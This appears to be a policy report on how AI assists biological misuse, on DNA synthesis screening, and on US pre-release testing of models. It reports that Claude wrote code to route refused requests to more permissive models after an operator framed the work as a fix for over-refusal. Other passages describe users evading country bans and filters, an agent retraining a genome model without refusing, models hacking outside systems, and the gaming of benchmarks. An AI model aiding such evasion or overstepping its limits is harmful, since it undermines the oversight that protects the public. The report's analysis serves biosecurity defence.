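The pilot was more informative about how people and models work together. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

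The researchers recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, so that there is room for improvement. Active Site's trial met this condition, but hardly anyone completed the core tasks with AI either. The task also has to be feasible for many people with AI, which is difficult to judge in advance.

### Novices at a computer

In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, AI made a far larger difference on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compares novices who had only the internet with novices who could also use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Both groups worked on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

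Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with AI as for those without it, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by slightly less, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5 percent and novices with AI scored 25.3 percent.

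The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small. Of the 57 participants, 47 mostly did a single coding task each, and the other ten answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. A few unusually able or careless people could have affected those results considerably.

Models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of novices with AI. Many participants checked the models' answers, and some probably replaced right answers with wrong ones. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with AI scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. A few participants had found questions from that test posted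 online, which may have raised their scores.

AI gave novices no advantage on one long virology task. They scored 58.2 percent without it and 53.4 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper the task was based on, and they suspect this removed most of the help AI could have given. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is right, AI helps novices largely by finding and selecting information, and helps less once they have the right document.

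The study also reports that 89.6 percent of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the figure covers participants whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty. Someone who met a refusal and rephrased the question might not have mentioned it. Only 11 percent of participants used Opus 4, the model Anthropic had released with stricter biology filters. The result raises concern about the safeguards of early 2025 but doesn't show how well later ones work.

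### Why the results differ

Model age explains why results from 2024 differ from later ones, but not why Active Site's trial and the computer-based study got different results, since both used models from around mid-2025. The main difference between the two is what participants had to do. A novice can often copy the one correct answer to a written question from the model, but producing a virus takes a long series of correct decisions that someone then has to carry out by hand.

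A mistake also sets a novice back further in a laboratory than on a test, where it loses one mark. In the computer-based study, novices with AI who said they were completely sure of an answer were right only about 45 percent of the time. In a laboratory, a novice with such misplaced confidence may not discover the mistake for days, and may then blame their own technique rather than the faulty instructions.

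Novices also did not make full use of the models. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of cells that were growing poorly might have helped a model find the problem. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. AI users' confidence in the models fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

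A METR post by one of the trial's authors notes that such trials measure a model's ability and its users' skill together. A trial can therefore underestimate the danger if real attackers have more time to learn, or if someone later builds software that makes the model easier to use. But participants had a working laboratory, free materials and no need for secrecy, so their success rates could overestimate what an attacker would achieve. The author doesn't know which error is larger.

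### Testing newer models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and participants received some of them only in the final weeks.

The METR author proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The trials would show how far the quick tests can be trusted. This approach would suit hosted models, whose developers can tighten safeguards if a trial reveals a greater risk than expected, but not open-weight models.

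Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what a repeat of Active Site's trial would find. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent with 2026 models and 11 percent by 2030. The forecasters had seen the 2025 result, but Rodriguez and colleagues had not yet shown how much of the failure came from bad advice that newer models no longer give. A repeat may therefore find more uplift than the forecasters expected.

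Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic scenario on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The gain is much clearer than in OpenAI's 2024 trial, but as in that trial, it is uncertain whether better plans would lead to better laboratory work.

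### Five cases on Anthropic's platform

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. In all five, the scientists got around the company's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic closed their accounts but did not name the people, institutions or countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
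|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform that the scientists used | Blocked a grant application, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Kept the work on two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
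| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of venom molecules and a tool for designing new ones | Left the work largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer | Assisted the research and co-wrote progress reports | Left the work largely unimpeded |

The chikungunya case shows that one company's refusal may achieve little. In May 2026, a filter blocked the grant application, and this led Anthropic to a platform where dozens of life scientists were using resold access to American models. Anthropic banned the operator, who regained access within days. The operator then changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

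In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the most dangerous parts of the work. The company estimates that these two models provided limited uplift, mostly by taking over routine work. That estimate is plausible for models of their ability, but Anthropic could not observe what happened in the laboratory.

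Claude helped with the other three projects because Anthropic had designed its filters to stop novices seeking help with known weapons. The orthopoxvirus application proposed to weaken a virus, and the venom project aimed to develop painkillers and other medicines. The same knowledge could be used for harm, but a filter strict enough to block it would also block much medical research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

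Nobody outside the projects knows what these scientists intended, and Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". Some details are suspicious. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute, although the application suggested that civilians would do it. The toxin researcher told Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in official progress reports. Hiding one's location is much weaker evidence of bad intent, because anyone in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve must hide it to use Claude.

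A scientist's intentions may also be a poor guide to how others will use the results. Anthropic points to the Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic science or defence work. But when the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

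It is equally unclear how much Claude added. The scientists were trained and had laboratories, and could have written a grant application themselves, though more slowly. Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat made worse by Claude. Measuring the uplift would require laboratory trials with experts. METR's author expects these to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

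## Biological design tools and the screening of DNA orders

One of the five projects that Anthropic found on its platform was building software to design new venom molecules. Biological design tools like this can propose molecules that no scientist has described, though they can't talk a beginner through an experiment as a chatbot can. A design does no harm until someone makes the molecule, which usually means ordering DNA from a company. Checks on those orders can therefore catch misuse whichever kind of AI the customer used.

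### How design tools differ from chatbots

Biological design tools learn from data such as gene sequences and the measured shapes of proteins, whereas chatbots learn mostly from text that people wrote and answer in words. A design tool might predict a protein's shape or generate the sequence of a new protein. Users of these tools have typically needed enough training to run scientific software and judge which results are worth testing in a laboratory.

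*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk varies with the type of tool. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, mainly helps scientists understand existing biology. Generative tools propose new proteins, some of which barely resemble natural ones. Genome models such as the Evo family can design systems of many genes that have to work together.

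Biological design tools are far cheaper to build than a leading language model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Three graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Developers often publish their tools openly. More than 100 researchers have endorsed biosecurity testing before release, but developers have done it for fewer than 2.5 percent of models. Most of the untested models may be harmless, but nobody can be sure which ones are without testing them.

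In 2025, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs produced viable viruses in the laboratory. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and doctors hope to use them against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The work matters for biosecurity because designing a whole genome is much harder than designing one protein.

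Evo 2 is weak evidence that AI could design a virus that spreads between people, because its developers deliberately left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) also explains that designing a transmissible agent is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. It found little empirical research on the risks of biological tools, since most studies had tested chatbots.

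### What coding agents change

AI agents can already run design tools for people who lack the skill to use them. Righetti and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, say agents could also increase the danger by helping people remove a tool's safeguards or build new tools for harmful purposes.

In one experiment, an AI engineer with no background in biology spent a weekend using Anthropic's Claude Code to retrain an open-weight genome model on data that its developers had withheld. Claude Code never refused or asked what the work was for. The retrained model clearly improved on the viruses it had trained on, but its gain on unfamiliar viruses was small enough to be due to chance. The engineer also had access to published code that an earlier expert team had lacked. The experiment is still good evidence that withholding data is only a weak safeguard for an open-weight model.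 Righetti and colleagues considered the actual risk low because better models were already public.

How much agents could help build new tools depends on what limits progress. AlphaFold 2 was cheap to train, but the protein data it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Agents make programming faster but don't make those experiments cheaper. If data is the main limit, a few datasets deserve more protection than the software. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that experts are concerned about data linking a virus's genes to traits such as transmissibility. Righetti and colleagues want researchers to prove their identity and purpose before they can use the most worrying new datasets. They think data is probably a strong limit, but some harmful tools may need little of it.

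General-purpose models know a great deal of biology, but answering questions about biology is a different skill from completing a design. On AISI's own unpublished questions about general biology, experiment design and laboratory techniques, people with doctorates or similar experience score about 40 percent. AISI reported in December 2025 that a model first beat them in 2024 and that later models have far surpassed them. AISI also found that models were getting better at helping to design plasmids, small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

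AI can help with a design, but a person still has to join the steps together. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with PhD biologists who have coding experience. The models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical tasks but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity. SecureBio concluded that AI was making some of the steps accessible to more people but was not yet automating the whole process.

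### How suppliers screen an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Before making the DNA, a supplier that screens orders uses software to compare the sequence with sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software finds a match, someone has to decide whether it indicates a hazard, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous relatives.

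The supplier also checks the customer, since a vaccine developer, for example, can have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus. It may verify that the customer's institution exists, has a plausible use for the sequence, and has any permission it needs. The supplier then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

Customer checks matter because nearly all matches come from legitimate scientists. As a hypothetical example, suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, five of them malicious. Software that catches all five and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others produces about 5,000 alerts, 99.9 percent of them about innocent customers. If staff can't resolve the alerts quickly, they will either delay research or start approving orders without much thought.

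Some laboratories now have benchtop synthesisers, which let them make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Screening then has to happen in the machine itself or through an online service that authorises each job.

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. This probably understates how many orders suppliers screen, because it counts small and large firms equally and misses those that screen without saying so. Companies that screen can also fail. In one test, a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 International Gene Synthesis Consortium members tested, all of which had promised to screen orders.

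Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030. More than 80 percent of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy that a criminal can't tell which suppliers are lax. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and each catches 90 percent of bad orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72 percent chance of being caught, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from them and has no chance of being caught this way.

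### Proteins that AI redesigned

Screening DNA orders by comparing sequences works badly if AI can change a protein's sequence while keeping its function. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used design tools to produce new versions of proteins of concern, entirely on a computer, and found that some screening software missed many of them. They told the software's makers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the versions judged most likely to work.

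It is uncertain how dangerous those 3 percent are, because a protein that a computer predicts will work may not. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues write that the severity of the flaw remained unclear because the original study had made none of the proteins. Their follow-up used safe substitutes. Zakaria and colleagues describe later tests of the updated software, in which performance varied between products and short pieces were still hard to recognise.

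An attacker would face the same uncertainty about which designs work, and each extra order would give a supplier another chance to notice something suspicious. That is a reason to check customers as carefully as sequences, since a better design tool doesn't help a fictitious company pass as a real one. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) also argue that standards should test what screening software can detect, because a rule that relies on a fixed list of sequences could soon be out of date.

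### Where screening is mandatory

Chemists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and in the mid-2000s companies developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010, and in 2024 it made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework within 90 days, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026.

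The table combines the new US policy with the position elsewhere in mid-2026, as Mehta and Hopkins describe it.

| Place | Status | Who must screen, or would have to |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued; full force in October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists |
| European Union | Proposed law; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
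| New Zealand | Bill stalled in a dispute over genetic modification | Suppliers, whoever funds their customers |
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; screening is voluntary |
| China | No national policy | Nobody; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

Under the US policy, federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The first stage of the 2024 framework had set the minimum at 200. Suppliers must also verify their customers' identities, report orders that the software flags to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines will have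 to block any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The biggest change is that suppliers will no longer vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, verify the screening services and test them with simulated attacks. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

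The policy works through funding, so it doesn't bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers may screen all customers anyway because running two systems is awkward, but a firm that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

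*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes scientists who see other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could split a dangerous sequence into small orders from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls mandatory, verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

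Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole US market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) explain in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* that suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged Congress to merge them and pass the merged bill early in its next term. Any bill that has not become law when the current term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

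Unusually, large suppliers support regulation, partly because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly written rules could entrench large suppliers, which can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Foreign suppliers would also have to comply with a US law to keep American customers, who buy roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA.

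### Thresholds for restricting tools

Screening catches a design only when someone tries to make it. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Berke, Haydon and colleagues at RAND propose acting earlier, through "if-then" rules that link specific hazardous capabilities of the tools to responses policymakers can prepare in advance. To give an invented example, if tests showed that a tool could reliably predict which mutations would help a virus evade vaccines, its developer would have to limit access to verified scientists.

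Such rules can be set without first calculating the full risk. An earlier workshop, described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, recommended them for that reason and suggested using measurable indicators instead of broad scenarios. Agreeing on the response beforehand also makes it harder for a developer or government to dismiss the danger once a valuable tool exists.

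But a threshold is useful only if someone tests whether a tool has crossed it, and developers test almost none of their tools. Open-weight tools must also be tested before release. Thresholds set too low would cover ordinary medical software, while those that require proof of a working pathogen would take effect too late. There may still be time to set them well. In August 2026, another RAND study's lead author said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

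### Accidents as well as attacks

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers should pay more attention to accidents. Most proposals assume that the danger comes from someone who intends harm, but accidents have long occurred in both legitimate laboratories and weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious experiments, and some will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories with little safety training.

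The number of laboratory accidents depends on how much work people do and how carefully they do it. If AI triples the number of risky experiments and halves the chance of an accident in each, accidents will still rise by 50 percent. Most accidents do little damage, so the increase matters mainly where people handle microbes that can spread.

GovAI wants people to show that they meet biosafety standards before they use the riskiest biological AI. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, safety conditions on grants and insurance, and rules for when automated laboratories must stop for human review. A determined attacker could satisfy many of these requirements, and GovAI presents them as a foundation for measures against misuse, not a replacement. But they would reduce harm even if no terrorist ever tried to use AI. The register would also provide evidence of how often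 AI advice contributes to accidents, which nobody knows now.

### The cost to medical research

The tools and datasets that worry biosecurity experts also help scientists develop medicines and vaccines, so every restriction also hinders medical research. Screening probably hinders it least, because scientists can still use any tool and only the orders that raise questions are delayed. Cost-benefit studies in the UK and EU, cited by Zakaria and colleagues, found that the potential harm from doing nothing substantially exceeded the cost of screening. These results depend heavily on the assumed probability of a rare catastrophe. Screening also burdens some organizations more than others. Esvelt expects the US policy to create a huge amount of work for universities' biosafety officers, and small suppliers in poorer countries may lack the staff to comply with several countries' rules.

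Limits on data and tools can do more damage. A scientist who tracks how a virus evades immunity may need a dataset that could also be used to train a harmful model. Schemes that admit only verified users favour people at well-known institutions, and may shut out a capable researcher at a small company or in a country with few recognised laboratories. The case for such limits is strongest for a narrow set of new data on viruses that could cause pandemics, where the danger is greatest and relatively few scientists need access. It is much weaker for protein design tools in general, because there is little evidence that most of them could cause serious harm.

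Gronvall would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against pandemics. These take longer to put in place than a screening rule and can't stop an attack from starting, but they don't restrict research and would also help against a natural outbreak.

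## How the United States tests models for national-security risk

Testing a model before its release could reveal a danger earlier than DNA screening can. The US government has arranged such tests since 2024, mostly through voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an additional, classified process to identify models with exceptional hacking ability, but the order created no equivalent for biology.

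### From the safety institute to CAISI

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or cover other frontier developers.

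In November 2024 the institute formed a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brought in specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, because NIST has expertise in measurement but little classified knowledge of weapons.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but not the voluntary agreements. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the later cyber order describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

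### The May 2026 agreements

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the Trump administration more willing to test models before release. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that White House cyber officials had met with technology companies and trade groups to discuss the security concerns. The officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments.

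On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Officials said the new agreements built on Biden-era ones, which the Trump administration had renegotiated (CGTN, 2026).

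CAISI then had agreements with five major US developers, not including Meta, but it had no legal power to delay or block a release, as Tech Jacks Solutions points out. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could warn the company and other agencies, but the company would still decide whether to release the model.

CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, because it can download them. Much of its published work covers Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI later published its results for Kimi K3, so the pause was either short or limited to some models.

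### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark is a process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both.

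Under the framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days of government access therefore come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. For example, if a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January, while the public might get it in April or not at all.

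Thirty days is long enough for many automated cyber tests. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, twelve consecutive runs of AISI's hardest cyber range would take about eight days. But thirty days is too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

The order also told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. These tasks are sensible, given how many unconfirmed reports maintainers received from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warns that a central store of sensitive details about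 models and cyber threats could attract attackers.

The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, or officials from using powers they have under other laws.

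### NSPM-11

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly about using AI rather than restricting it. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable, controllable and lawful. The Pentagon had already announced agreements in May to run models from eight AI companies on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum.

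The memorandum also covers AI developers' own security. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains that the NSA's AI Security Center is to work with willing companies on joint attack exercises, personnel vetting, data-centre security and protection against distillation. The Energy Department is to support a secure "test range" for national-security uses of AI.

The two documents make the government both a tester and a major customer. Officials therefore have a practical reason to learn how a model fails, since their own staff will depend on it, but also a reason to want powerful models sooner. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security, but also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

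### A framework the public cannot read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, and companies without an invitation could not see it.

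Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. These officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release.

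The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models. The exclusion leaves a large gap, because open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro trail closed ones in hacking by only a few months.

The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still private on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether companies can still share models with foreign governments. It appears to have remained private into December.

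### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order on terminology and a safety accord with six companies. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Nextgov/FCW).

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but the order does not change how anyone tests a model. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. It can therefore cover ordinary software, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Existing rules, contracts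 and grants keep the old wording. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more about safety. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that frontier developers should have.

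| Layer | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports |

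The first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed such incidents in the preceding months. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The article also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal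 safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal checks achieve little if executives can ignore them, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the more important additions. But both still report to the company, and none of the four layers gives government testers access to a model.

In December 2026, US testing still depended on companies' consent because Congress had not made pre-release testing compulsory. The accord added private checks to CAISI's agreements and the June framework.

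### Who assesses biological risk

The June order covers only hacking. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, and its text does not mention biological or chemical weapons. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a virus would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The leaked description of the framework refers more broadly to "national security risks", but without a definition, outsiders cannot tell whether those include biology.

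The gap may be smaller than it looks for general-purpose models, because their abilities in hacking and biology have risen together. A model that crosses the cyber threshold will probably be strong in biology too, and the government could test both abilities while it has access. But biological design tools, such as models that design genomes, have no hacking ability to measure, and many are open-weight, which would exclude them anyway.

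Biological testing falls mainly to CAISI, whose mandate includes it, and to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have much of the government's weapons expertise. The table, based mostly on Horizon's account, shows how the work is divided.

| Body | Part in testing or defence | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Designates covered frontier models and helps build the benchmark | Yes | No role under the order |
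| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Offer weapons expertise and classified facilities | Possible | Possible, with no task under the order |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark and leads the clearinghouse | Yes | No |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmark and defends civilian agencies | Yes | No |

Little is public about how these bodies test for biological risk. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 measured the model's safeguards more than its ability to help in a laboratory. Los Alamos, which ran the small pilot with beginners, is an Energy Department weapons laboratory. Like Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, it has the classified facilities to study real threats, which a public test can't safely include. In mid-2025 Kratsios named the Energy Department, the military and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate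 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk.

The order sets no biological threshold, so the most detailed public thresholds are the developers' own, such as Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. The accord also leaves companies to monitor biological and chemical risks themselves. The government has more control over a later step, the supply of synthetic DNA, because its new screening policy covers suppliers to federally funded scientists.

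Some experts think biology will soon need more attention. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects it to have a "Mythos moment", when a model's abilities force the government to act. Horizon adds that many others are sceptical. If Ball is right, officials will need tests that take months to develop. If they waited for such a model to appear, they would have to write a policy after it already existed, as they did with hacking in April 2026.

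### Secrecy and security

The order classifies the benchmarking process, with good reason. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from a detailed cyber benchmark which techniques the government fears most.

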